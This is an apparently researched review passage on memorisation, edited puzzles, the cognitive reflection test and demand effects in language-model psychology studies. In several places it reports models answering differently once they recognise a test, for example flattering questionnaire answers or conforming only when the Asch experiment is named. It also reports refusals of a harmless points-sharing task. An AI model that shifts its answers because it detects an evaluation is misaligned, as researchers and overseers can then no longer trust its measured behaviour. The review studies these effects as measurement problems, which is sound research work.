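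Templates usually keep ordinary people and objects, about which a model already has expectations. Inventing the words as well removes those expectations. *DERELAB* (2026), a test of how models revise their beliefs, uses a program to generate pronounceable nonsense names such as Kitylu and Deraw. It measures confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for what one already believes more readily than evidence against it, as the model's accuracy on supporting evidence minus its accuracy on contradicting evidence. A model can't have read whether Kitylus fly, so prior knowledge about them can't explain a gap between the two accuracies. The gap could still arise because contradictions are harder to process, rather than because the model prefers its own view.

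### Edits that change the right answer

When a rewritten item keeps the same answer, a model can succeed by recognising the original problem. Researchers can prevent this by making a small edit that changes the answer, so that a model relying on memory will get it wrong.

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) did this with 97 well-known puzzles in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, editing each so that the answer became obvious. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? The answer is no, and proving it takes some mathematics. The edited version has 15 purple chameleons, so each can meet a yellow one and they all become maroon. GPT-4o solved 75.3% of the original puzzles but only 19.6% of the edited versions. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning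 model, fell from 87.6% to 74.2%.

A model might fail the easy versions because it can't do that kind of reasoning. To check, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the edited puzzles with the same logic but a new setting. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who switch teams whenever they meet a rival.

| Model | Original puzzle | Edited puzzle | Edited puzzle in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
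| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| OpenAI o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| OpenAI o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models that took this test, including the five here, did better in the new setting than on the version that resembled the famous puzzle, so inability can't explain all the failures. The written solutions also support this conclusion. In 31 of its 97 solutions to the edited puzzles, GPT-4o reached a wrong answer by giving almost exactly the solution to the original, and o1 did the same in 22. But o3 did no worse on these 64 edited puzzles than on the originals, so having read the original puzzle doesn't necessarily interfere with solving the edited one.

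Newer models still show the effect when they answer without extended reasoning. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 riddles to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the edited version he rides out on Monday, so there is no trick. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the riddles and 50.7% on the edited versions. One hundred people did better on the edited versions, averaging 80.5%, compared with 50.5% on the riddles. Looking for a trick accounted for 90.8% of the models' mistakes on the edited versions.

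Fascendini and colleagues also tested memorisation directly by giving each model the first 40% of every riddle and asking it to continue. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it (odds ratio 1.43) and the less likely it was to solve the edited version (odds ratio 0.76). General skill at riddles should have helped with both versions, or at least not hurt. This is some of the best evidence that memorising an item can cause a model both to solve the original and to fail on the rewrite.

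It is less certain how memory of the original riddle leads to the wrong answer. A model may retrieve the old answer without detecting the edit. Or it may detect the edit but treat it as a typing mistake in a well-known riddle, especially since "How is this possible?" makes little sense when a cowboy stays from Friday to Monday. Malek and colleagues moved the problem to a new setting, which would prevent either error, so their results don't show which one occurs. The comparison with people is also uneven, because Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from participants who already knew a riddle. Someone who knew it by heart might well make the same mistake as the models.

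In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger claim, that a model can stand in for human participants. They took 30 descriptions of good or bad behaviour from earlier studies and reworded them to change the meaning while keeping most of the words. In one, a person who cut off a local elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him". In another, an elderly neighbour shut out of a lift became an elderly mosquito. The items test moral judgement rather than reasoning, but the study is of particular interest because it included Centaur, which Binz and colleagues trained on people's choices in psychology experiments.

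The 374 human participants rated either the original or the reworded items from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). On the original items, all four models' ratings correlated with the human ratings at between 0.97 and 0.99. Nearly all of those items were plainly good or plainly bad, so a model could get a very high correlation just by telling the two groups apart.

| Rater | Correlation between original and reworded ratings | Average change in rating |
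|---|---|---|
| People | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| Centaur | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.42 |

GPT-4o mini's ratings hardly changed with the new meanings. People's average rating for the beard went from −2.94 to 0.48, but GPT-4o mini's only went from −3.90 to −3.82. Centaur's responses changed more, but no more than one would expect from Llama, the model it was built on, so training on millions of human choices seems to have made little difference here.

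The case against Centaur is less clear than the case against the OpenAI models. The gap between Centaur's correlation of 0.83 and the human correlation of 0.54 was not significant once Schröder and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. A separate analysis did find that the line that best predicts reworded ratings from original ones differed between Centaur and people (*p* = 0.003). Some of the new sentences were also very odd, such as one about a man who stops his wife from leaving earth or interacting with aliens, and people may have given middling ratings because they didn't know what to make of them. Schröder and colleagues also didn't check whether the models had memorised the original sentences, so the models' correlations could be due to insensitivity to small changes in wording rather than memorisation.

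Other critics have doubted that Centaur uses the content of an experiment at all, because it kept much of its accuracy when they removed the instructions or left only the participant's earlier choices. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this on fourteen smaller models trained on the same data. They kept each participant's earlier choices but replaced the details of the stimuli and feedback with generic placeholders. This removed 75.7% of what the models had gained from training and pushed them below chance. The small models evidently rely on the content, and Centaur may too, but Oh and Gobet did not run this test on it.

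### Experiments newer than the model

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists three ways to rule out leakage from the training data: running a new study, which has new items and new results, training one's own model, and using only models whose training data is public. Only the first is available for the commercial models that most psychologists want to study.

Even a recently published experiment may be familiar to a model. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reconstructed two experiments, published in 2025 and 2026, on how people respond to learning what others think about climate change. Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised the 2026 experiment in 20 out of 20 attempts, but it never reproduced the published survey figure on which the experiment was based. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether a model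 recognises a study and whether it remembers the study's numbers.

Shao and colleagues also point out that if an experiment had only a small effect on people, a model that ignores the experimental treatment will come close to the human result. Sonnet matched people's intentions to speak about climate change on three of the four measures, but a prediction of no effect would have matched those three as well. The treatment did shift people's beliefs about what others think, by 0.351 standard deviations, but it shifted Sonnet's answers by only 0.065.

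They applied the same check to GPT-4's published predictions for a large set of survey experiments. GPT-4 came within 0.2 standard deviations of the human effect in 58 of 156 comparisons, but predicting no effect would have come that close in 42 of those 58. The other 16 are better evidence, because a model that ignored the treatments would be expected to produce only one or two. A new study is therefore a useful control only if its effect is too large for a model to match by ignoring the treatment.

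New experiments can also show how far a model's similarity to people extends. Oh and Gobet's fourteen models, trained on human choices in psychology experiments, all predicted new participants in those experiments better than any model tested without that training. On 18 experiments left out of the training, only three of the fourteen beat the best model without it, so what they had learned about human choices largely failed to transfer. Even these results may overstate how well the models generalize, because the 18 experiments were left out of only the final stage of training, and the underlying models' earlier training data could have included descriptions of them.

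### When a rewrite misleads

A model's accuracy may drop on a rewritten item because it had memorised the original, which is the usual interpretation, or because the rewrite is harder. Jiang and colleagues also tried a puzzle about finding the fastest of 25 horses when only five can race at a time. Some versions changed both the animals and the numbers, such as one with 36 bunnies and six to a race, which changes the arithmetic as well as the story. Clumsy wording, longer sentences and a different order of options can also make a rewrite harder. Testing both versions on people who know neither, or on a model whose published training data contains neither, would show whether they are equally difficult.

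Rewritten items can also be too easy, which hides a real problem. *Shortcuts or Memorisation? (2026)* describes new items for a language test in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Eight models scored between 93% and 100% on them, better than on the old test. The study also removed the nouns from the new items, which should make many of them impossible to solve properly. The models still kept 50% to 75% of their advantage over chance on items in the style of the old test, compared with 37% to 57% on items written to avoid giving clues. New items in the old style can therefore contain the same kinds of clues, and a model can do well on them without remembering the item or having the ability the test is supposed to measure.

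The rewritten items may also not be new, since the training data may already contain semantic duplicates of them, like those that Spiesberger and colleagues found. Having a language model write the items doesn't solve this, because it learned from much the same text as the models under test and is likely to reuse familiar stories. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 write their items, and Malek and colleagues had o1 and Gemini write the first drafts of their puzzles in new settings. Even items that are new don't stay new for long. Jiang, Malek and Fascendini and their colleagues all put their items online, where the developers of later models could collect them.

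A model may still recognise the experimental paradigm even when a rewritten item is new and equally difficult. A short biography followed by a choice between a job and the same job plus a hobby is recognisably a conjunction problem, whatever the person's name. A model that has learned to pick the shorter option will answer every such rewrite correctly without working out any probabilities, while one that has learned that people usually choose the longer option may reproduce the human error just as reliably. To distinguish these learned responses from real reasoning or a real human-like shortcut, the researcher has to change the problem's form as well as its content, for instance by asking for the two probabilities in separate conversations so that the model never sees the options side by side.

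## Are cognitive-reflection answers remembered or worked out?

The psychologist Shane Frederick introduced the cognitive reflection test in 2005 with three questions. In the best known, the bat-and-ball problem, the two cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10, and the two together would cost $1.20. If the ball costs *x* dollars, then

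*x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10

so 2*x* = 0.10, and the ball costs 5 cents.

Psychologists usually take "10 cents" as a sign that someone accepted the first answer that came to mind, and "5 cents" as a sign that they stopped to check it. They often call quick, automatic thinking System 1 and slow, deliberate thinking System 2. Neither inference is certain, because someone can think hard and still get the sum wrong, and someone good at algebra may see the right answer at once. A person or language model that has seen the problem before may also just remember the answer.

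### A small edit that separates memory from arithmetic

Suppose we change the bat-and-ball question so that the bat costs $1.00 instead of $1.00 more than the ball. The total is still $1.10, so the ball costs 10 cents. A person or model that answers 5 cents, which is correct for the famous version, is probably answering that version instead.

That answer could come from remembering the number or remembering a method. The original problem has a simple formula, (total − difference) / 2, which a solver might apply to any problem that looks similar. Changing the prices as well distinguishes these possibilities. Suppose a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1.00 more than the camera in one version and $1.00 in the other. The table shows the price, in cents, that each kind of solver would give for the ball or the camera.

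| How the solver answers | Bat costs $1.00 more | Bat costs $1.00 | Potato costs $1.00 more | Potato costs $1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts one number from the other | 10 (wrong) | 10 | 40 (wrong) | 40 |
| Remembers the famous answer | 5 | 5 (wrong) | 5 (wrong) | 5 (wrong) |
| Applies the formula to any similar problem | 5 | 5 (wrong) | 20 | 20 (wrong) |
| Works from the wording | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |

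### People who have met the test before

Some people make the mistake the edit is designed to catch. In *Upon Repeated Reflection*, Woike (2019) tested workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where some people take part in hundreds of studies. Of the 479 who saw the edited question, 83.5% correctly answered 10 cents and 13.3% answered 5 cents. In earlier studies, at least 98% of participants solved equally easy problems about other objects, such as a magazine and a banana.

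Woike's wording still included "more than the ball", so some of these people could have misread the question and worked out the answer to the original. But they answered faster than those who got it right and had completed far more tasks on the site, which suggests that they remembered the answer.

Woike assigned participants to the versions at random, so the results can be used to estimate how much memory contributes to ordinary scores. On the original question, 43.5% were right. If 13.3% of everyone given that question also answered 5 cents without reading carefully, memory would account for nearly a third of the correct answers. When the problem was about a golden bat and ball with new prices, 36.6% were right, which suggests that remembering the number adds only about 7 percentage points. Both estimates are rough, but on either one, most people who got the original right could solve the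 problem.

Most people learn very little from retaking the Cognitive Reflection Test. Meyer, Zhou and Frederick (2018), in *The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test*, followed 14,053 Mechanical Turk workers, some of whom took it as many as 25 times. Scores rose by an average of 0.024 items per exposure. At that rate, one extra correct answer would take about 42 exposures. Participants missed 90% of the problems they had missed the time before.

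Almost all the improvement came from the minority who kept spending time on the questions. They also did better on a modified test with different answers, so they had learned how to solve the problems, not just the answers.

Studies that ask people whether they have seen the test before suggest a much larger benefit from having seen it, 0.829 items in this sample. Meyer and colleagues found that this estimate is misleading, because people who are good at the problems are also more likely to remember having seen them.

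The figure of 0.024 is weak evidence about language models, because the participants usually got no feedback, whereas a model's training text often gives the answer and explains it. Likewise, Yax and colleagues' small model improved only when they trained it on the answers.

Meyer and colleagues also argue that remembering the answer needn't make the test less valid. A person who doubts their first answer, looks up the solution and remembers it has shown much the same disposition that the test is meant to measure. This defence works for people but not for language models, whose remembered answers reflect the training text their developers collected rather than the model's own choice to look something up.

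### Errors that appeared and then vanished

To reduce the role of memory, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) used 150 new items, 50 modelled on each of Frederick's three questions.

| Original question | Right answer | Tempting answer | One of the new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more. What does the ball cost? | 5 cents | 10 cents | The potato and the camera |
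| 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. How long do 100 machines take to make 100? | 5 minutes | 100 minutes | 7 people tailor 7 jackets in 7 hours. How long do 4 people take to tailor 4? |
| A patch of lily pads doubles daily and covers a lake in 48 days. When did it cover half? | 47 days | 24 days | A bat colony doubles daily and fills a cave in 60 days. When was the cave half full? |

They gave the items to a series of OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and to 500 people, each of whom answered one item of each type. They excluded 45 of the people for using a language model or other outside help.

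| | Right | Tempting answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 babbage | 15% | under 5% | over 80% |
| GPT-3 curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |

The smallest models mostly gave answers that made little sense. Even their correct answers look accidental, because all but one were to items like the one about the machines, where repeating the most frequent number in the question gives the right answer. The larger davinci models could process the questions well enough to produce the intuitive but wrong answer, and did so 70% to 90% of the time, more often than people did. ChatGPT and GPT-4 mostly avoided this error.

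Recall of particular answers is a poor explanation for the rise in errors. To say that the cave was half full after 30 days, a model has to halve the 60 in the question, and it is unlikely to have seen this question before. Inability to do the arithmetic is also a poor explanation. In an earlier report on this research, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, davinci-003 scored 100% on the bat-and-ball items when the "more than" phrase was removed. In the later report, it solved none of the standard bat-and-ball items unless it first saw worked examples.

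This matches the first row of the table of solvers, where the solver just subtracts. It also fits the usual explanation of the human error, that people solve an easier problem instead. Similar edits to the other two types, such as removing the word "doubles", raised davinci-003's accuracy to 86% and 98%, so its errors depended on particular cues in the wording. The model could have learned these shortcuts from ordinary writing or from discussions of the test, and we can't tell which from its answers.

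The fall in errors is harder to explain. ChatGPT and GPT-4 usually wrote out their reasoning before answering, while davinci-003 didn't. When Hagendorff and colleagues told davinci-003 to use algebra, its tempting but wrong answers fell from 80% to 29%. But its correct answers rose only from 5% to 28%, because it often made mistakes in setting up or carrying out the algebra.

Conversely, they told the newer models to give the shortest possible answer without explanation. ChatGPT's accuracy barely changed. GPT-4 gave the tempting answer 10% of the time, up from none, but still got 88% right. Written reasoning therefore helped a little, but GPT-4 could solve most items without it.

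A model can acquire that ability by seeing enough solved examples. With two worked examples of the same type before each question, davinci-003's accuracy on the machine items rose from 2% to 92%. It took seven examples to reach 92% on the lily-pad items and 30 to reach 78% on the bat-and-ball items. Each type has a short rule that a model can learn: repeat the time given (machines), subtract one day (lily pads), or halve the difference between the two prices (bat and ball).

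Hagendorff and Fabi think it unlikely that OpenAI trained ChatGPT and GPT-4 specifically on these tests, and suggest general training in step-by-step reasoning as a better explanation. But these newer models may have learned the same rules from the many solved versions in ordinary web text, without anyone at OpenAI intending it.

The new items can't rule out this possibility because they are so similar to the old ones. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) had language models write their own cognitive-reflection items and set a stricter standard by requiring each new item to differ substantively from the published ones. The potato and camera items would probably not meet that standard.

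Hagendorff and colleagues' other task, 50 questions with false assumptions such as where whales have their gills, is better evidence of a general improvement. No formula solves these questions, and according to Hagendorff and Fabi, davinci-003 went along with the false assumption in 72% of them, even though it answered correctly when they tested it on the relevant facts. GPT-4 did so in only 8%. OpenAI may have trained the newer models to challenge false assumptions, but that wouldn't explain their better arithmetic, and it would be a coincidence if two unrelated changes had arrived together.

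The rise and fall in shortcut answers fits growing skill better than recall of answers. The small models couldn't follow the questions, the davinci models followed them well enough to take a shortcut, and the later models had learned to do better. Some of that skill may be memory of a rule learned from hundreds of copies of the same three problems.

### Current models can make the error on request

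Later models often answer every item correctly. In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) gave several recent models two four-item reflection tests. One was CRT2, a published alternative to Frederick's test. In one CRT2 item, the model must say how much dirt is in a hole 3 feet deep, wide and long. The correct answer is none, because a hole contains no dirt, but the tempting answer is 27 cubic feet.

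Weatherhead and colleagues compiled the other test themselves, and nobody had published human answers to it before the models' training cutoff. But its items were not all new, since between 5% and 32% of the human participants had seen each one before.

The models played characters who differed in personality and in how reflective they were. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered every question correctly for all 471 characters in each of four runs, about 15,000 answers in total, even when it had been told the character was unreflective. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a tempting but wrong answer once in 2,400 responses.

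By contrast, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the tempting answer to 33.3% of the CRT2 questions, the same as the estimated rate for people who hadn't seen them before. On the other test, its rate was 25.5%, compared with 41.1% for people. Three details suggest that this was role-play rather than the return of a human weakness.

- Turning off extended thinking, the reasoning a model does before it answers, removed most of the errors. Errors that came from hasty thinking should have become more common.
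- Half of Sonnet 5's characters got full marks on CRT2, and only 20% scored two or three out of four, compared with 73% of people.
- Scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.36 in people, but at least 0.88 in Sonnet 5 and the two other models whose scores varied.

A model would produce this pattern if the character's description determined whether it gave tempting answers across both tests. Weatherhead and colleagues suggest something similar, that the models applied a general way of answering these tests, whereas people's reflection interacts with each item. To give tempting answers deliberately, a model has to distinguish them from other wrong answers. The errors are therefore better evidence that the models had learned the test paradigm than that they failed to reflect.

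### Famous puzzles whose textbook answer is now wrong

Many current models get full marks on ordinary reflection items, so puzzles edited to make the well-known answer wrong are more informative. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 158 simple puzzles in Chinese and changed a condition in each so that the usual method would fail. In one original puzzle, two cars start 300 km apart, drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, and meet after about 2.3 hours. In the edited version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet.

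OpenAI's reasoning model o1 solved 86.1% of the original puzzles but only 29.9% of the edited ones. DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 86.5% to 22.7%. These gaps probably exaggerate the effect of memory, because Yan and colleagues chose originals that leading models could already solve. Thirty-two of the edited puzzles have no solution, and o1 gave that answer in under 14% of its attempts, perhaps because puzzles in books nearly always have a solution. But leaving those 32 out would raise o1's score only to about 34%.

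To check whether the models were treating the edits as typos, Yan and colleagues told them that the puzzles contained no errors and asked them to follow the literal wording. This raised o1's score on the edited puzzles to 41.0%, but DeepSeek-R1's only to 26.3%. The average gain across all models was about 5 percentage points. The models' correction of supposed typos therefore explains some of the failures, especially o1's, but not most of them.

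*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a correction made explicitly in a model's answer. In the classic puzzle, three ants at the corners of a triangle each choose a direction at random and walk along the edges. They avoid a collision only if they all go the same way, which happens in two of the eight possible combinations, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the edited version, the ants all "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they can't collide. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4, and one response explicitly interpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". That is a sensible reading of an odd sentence, so the error is partly due to the puzzle's wording.

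Leading models solved nearly all the original puzzles, but on the full set of 149 edited puzzles, OpenAI's o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 54.4%. The older GPT-4o, which doesn't use extended reasoning, scored 29.5%. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues present the gap between o3 and GPT-4o as a benefit of thinking, but the two models differ in other ways.

Yan and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running Claude 3.7 Sonnet both with and without extended thinking. It solved 25.1% of the edited puzzles with thinking and 26.8% without. *BrainBench* (2026) tested models on different kinds of brain-teaser. On questions that depend on a negation or an exception, GPT-5.4 with thinking had the lowest score (47%) and the much weaker GPT-4o mini had the highest (73%). Extra reasoning doesn't reliably make a model read the question more carefully.

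The effect of memorisation also varies between models. Fascendini and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised the study's riddles about equally well. Both completed 43% of the riddles almost word for word and solved at least 96% of the originals. But on the edited riddles, Claude was right 34.6% of the time and Gemini 86.0%, so a model can evidently memorise a riddle and still answer an edited version correctly. Claude looked for a trick in an estimated 78% of its answers to the edited riddles, and Gemini in about 3%.

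## Does naming the experiment change the model's answer?

Rewriting a task shows how far a model depends on having seen it before. To study demand characteristics, researchers can leave the task alone and change what they tell the model about it. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, used this approach with people, and their measure works equally well for language models:

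demand effect = (effect in the named condition) − (effect in the blind condition)

Each effect on the right is a difference, such as how much more often people choose a safe option when it is described as a gain than as a loss. If naming the experiment doesn't change the effect, the result is zero, however large the effect is. The result would also be zero if the subject recognised the experiment in both conditions, so a zero doesn't prove that the subject was unaware of it.

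### The design of PsyAgentBench

Bose built PsyAgentBench, a set of classic experiments adapted for language models, to compare named and blind prompts. The named prompts identify the experiment, for example as a replication of the Asch conformity experiment, while the blind ones present the same task as a routine exercise, with no psychological vocabulary.

Bose combined these two conditions with two kinds of content, the textbook version and an invented one with the same structure, and three persona settings. The model received no persona, a sentence describing it as warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony, or a sentence describing it as sceptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing. Bose ran each of the 12 combinations with 20 random seeds and 8 to 12 items per seed. The seed set the order of the items and sometimes which ones appeared. The released data contain 41,904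 trials, including those from two experiments that Bose set aside because they didn't carry over to language models.

### Conformity on the Asch task

In Solomon Asch's experiment, a person says which of three lines matches a reference line. The answer is obvious, but several actors posing as participants first give the same wrong answer. People go along with them about 37% of the time. In Bose's version, five scripted participants write their answers in a shared transcript before the model gives its own. The invented version replaces the lines with strings of symbols.

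The table shows how often three open-weight models followed the group when they had no persona, based on 120 answers per cell.

| Model | Content | Blind | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | Lines | 0% | 83.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | Symbols | 0% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | Lines | 0% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | Symbols | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | Lines | 0% | 0% |
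| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | Symbols | 0.9% | 0.8% |

When the experiment wasn't named, gpt-oss never followed the group, so the 83.3% can't come from a general tendency to go along with others. The model also doesn't seem to have misjudged the lines. In one response it wrote that it was following the group's consensus even though the correct line was 15 units long. A model's explanation doesn't reliably show how it reached its answer, but this one is hard to reconcile with a simple mistake.

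The 83.3% is also more than twice the human rate, so the model did not reproduce the published figure. It may have acted out the experiment's best-known lesson, that people give in to the group, which could well lead it to conform nearly every time.

The effect of naming the experiment was less than half as large on the symbols, so some of it may depend on the familiar line task. Llama 3.3 70B showed a sharper contrast when given both the name and the warm persona, following the group on 46.2% of the line trials but only 3.8% of the symbol trials, as we would expect if its knowledge were tied to the original task. The symbols were harder for the Llama models, with error rates of up to 10% when no group was present, but that should have made them more likely to follow the group. With the same persona, gpt-oss conformed on 96.7% of the line trials and 85.8% of the symbol trials.

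### Framing on familiar and invented content

Bose tested framing only on gpt-oss. In the textbook scenario, a disease outbreak, the subject chooses between a programme with a certain outcome and a gamble. The effect is the share of responses that choose the certain outcome when the outcomes are described as gains, minus the share when they are described as losses. In people it is about 0.50.

| Scenario | Blind | Named | Demand effect |
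|---|---|---|---|
| Disease outbreak | 0.020 | 0.619 | 0.599 |
| Invented, non-medical | 0.019 | 0.787 | 0.768 |

In the blind condition, gpt-oss nearly always took the certain option. When Bose named the experiment, the model took the certain option in 99.4% of the disease problem's gain trials but only 37.5% of its loss trials.

The larger effect on invented content is evidence against recall of the published percentages, since recall should have made the effect strongest on the disease problem. Knowledge of the paradigm could still explain the result, because it applies to any scenario and may even produce a bigger gap where no remembered figure limits it. Imperatrice and colleagues had tested Jev without a label and found the usual framing effect only on the original task.

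The comparison rests on one disease problem and one invented problem. The difference between 0.619 and 0.787 is too large to be sampling error with about 160 answers per cell, but those answers are repeated responses to the same problem. Another invented problem might have given a smaller effect than the disease problem.

The sceptical persona's answers are another sign that gpt-oss was using what it knew about the expected result. In the named condition, this persona reversed the framing effect, to −0.319 on the disease problem and −0.456 on the invented one. Mummolo and Peterson mention a similar possibility in people, "negativistic" subjects who do the opposite of what they think the researcher wants. To do that reliably, a subject has to know what the researcher expects. In the blind condition, the persona's framing effect was near zero on the disease problem (0.037) but already −0.144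 on the invented one, so naming the experiment doesn't account for the whole reversal on the invented problem.

### Sunk costs and refusals

The name had no such influence on sunk costs. People are about 35 percentage points more likely to continue a failing project if they have already invested in it. For gpt-oss the difference was exactly zero in nine of the 12 conditions and never more than two points in the others. (Naming the experiment also made little difference to anchoring.)

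A model that can act out a framing experiment has presumably also been trained on descriptions of the sunk-cost fallacy, so exposure to the usual result is evidently not enough to make a model reproduce it. The scenarios may be part of the reason, because they state that continuing has poor prospects and that stopping is more cost-effective. If the model always chose to stop, its answers could not show an effect of past spending. The word "fallacy", which often follows "sunk cost", may also mark the human answer as a mistake to avoid. Either way, the result is good evidence that this model ignores sunk costs when the scenario spells out the right choice, but weaker evidence about less obvious cases.

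In the minimal-group experiment, people who belong to a group for a trivial reason, such as preferring Paul Klee's paintings to Wassily Kandinsky's, give more money or points to their own group. gpt-oss often refused when asked to share out points. The table shows how often it refused without a persona.

| Groups | Blind | Named |
|---|---|---|
| Klee and Kandinsky | 14.4% | 23.8% |
| Invented groups, assigned by coin flip | 19.4% | 10.0% |

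Bose suggests that for the invented groups, the name made it clear that the task was a harmless exercise. But that doesn't explain why the same information increased refusals for the painters' groups. Each change is only a little over twice its standard error, even if we treat all 160 answers in a cell as independent, so the reversal may not be real. The effect of a persona is much clearer, since gpt-oss refused at most 4.4% of the time with either of the two personas.

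Refusals are a problem for the measurement. In the named condition with the painters' groups, 38 of the 160 answers were missing, so any average has to come from the other 122. If the model tended to refuse when it would otherwise have favoured its own group, the remaining answers would understate its favouritism, and by different amounts in different conditions. Bose nearly missed the refusals because the software searched for refusal phrases with straight apostrophes and the model wrote curly ones, so the refusals at first looked like formatting errors.

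### A cue or an instruction?

PsyAgentBench is the work of one researcher, and four of its five completed experiments used only gpt-oss. In the fifth, naming the experiment had no effect on either Llama model unless the model was also given a persona, so the other results may not hold for models other than gpt-oss.

It is also unclear why naming the experiment has an effect. A model trained to follow instructions may take "a conformity experiment" as a hint to conform. gpt-oss does take short descriptions very literally. In one of the experiments that Bose set aside, another participant either did or didn't do the model a favour before making a burdensome request. The model always agreed with the warm persona and almost never agreed with the sceptical one, whether or not it had received the favour.

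Bose has proposed, but not yet run, a wrong-label test that would help show whether the name itself matters. The researcher would give the model the Asch task but call it a study of anchoring. If the model responds to the name, it should stop conforming, and it might start treating the numbers in the transcript as anchors. If it only needs a cue that it is in an experiment, and identifies which one from the task, it should keep conforming.

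Using a wrong label wouldn't show whether the model's answer comes from the hint in the word "conformity" or from what it learned in training about Asch's findings, since both depend on the right name. A researcher could separate the two by calling the task "a replication of Asch (1951)", which identifies the experiment without describing the behaviour, or by keeping the correct name and adding a false expectation, such as that participants usually resist the group. The sunk-cost result is some evidence that the model isn't simply following the hint, because the name "sunk cost" should have worked as a hint too.

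### Making a good impression on questionnaires

A label can also influence answers without indicating which result the researcher expects. Personality questionnaires are the best-studied case, because some answers make a better impression than others. Psychologists call the tendency to choose those answers social desirability bias. Mummolo and Peterson point out that it differs from a demand effect in the strict sense, since the flattering answer may not be the one that supports the hypothesis.

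Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave a 100-item Big Five questionnaire to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They varied the number of questions in each prompt and started a new session every time. When GPT-4 saw 20 questions at once instead of one, its average neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 on a five-point scale, and its scores for the other four traits, which are more admired, rose. The average shift was 1.2 human standard deviations.

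GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify questions as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time when shown five together. That suggests the models were responding to recognizing the test, but a longer prompt could affect the answers in other ways. Salecha and colleagues addressed this in a second experiment, where they gave GPT-4 one question at a time and told it that the question came from a Big Five survey. The label shifted its answers about as much as seeing five questions together did.

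Memory of the exact items doesn't explain the shift well, because paraphrased questions produced a similar one. A tendency to agree with whatever the question states can explain only part of it, because the shift fell by only about half when Salecha and colleagues reversed the items by adding negations. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, used a similar method with questionnaires on anxiety, depression, drinking and lifestyle. Four OpenAI models answered as a random member of the public, seeing either one item at a time or the whole questionnaire. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the models gave healthier answers when they saw the whole questionnaire. GPT-4o mini's depression score, for example, fell from 17.5 to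 5.6 out of 27.

But those 14 shifts also brought the models closer to the published averages for the general population. On the lifestyle questionnaire, where the human average is 73.9 out of 100, the models scored between 60 and 64 when given the items separately and between 71 and 75 when given the whole questionnaire. A model that imitated an ordinary person better when it had more context would produce the same pattern. O'Malley accepts that the design can't show that the models inferred they were being assessed, and no condition named the questionnaire. Salecha and colleagues' results with labelled single questions are therefore better evidence of a demand effect.

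*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) measured how much a direct request can change models' answers. Nine models played 50 invented characters and answered a personality questionnaire either honestly or so as to make the best possible impression. The scores shifted considerably on ordinary rating scales. They shifted much less when the models had to compare two statements that were about equally flattering, because the instruction to make a good impression gives little basis for choosing between such statements. The answers in this format still largely matched the characters' assigned personalities.

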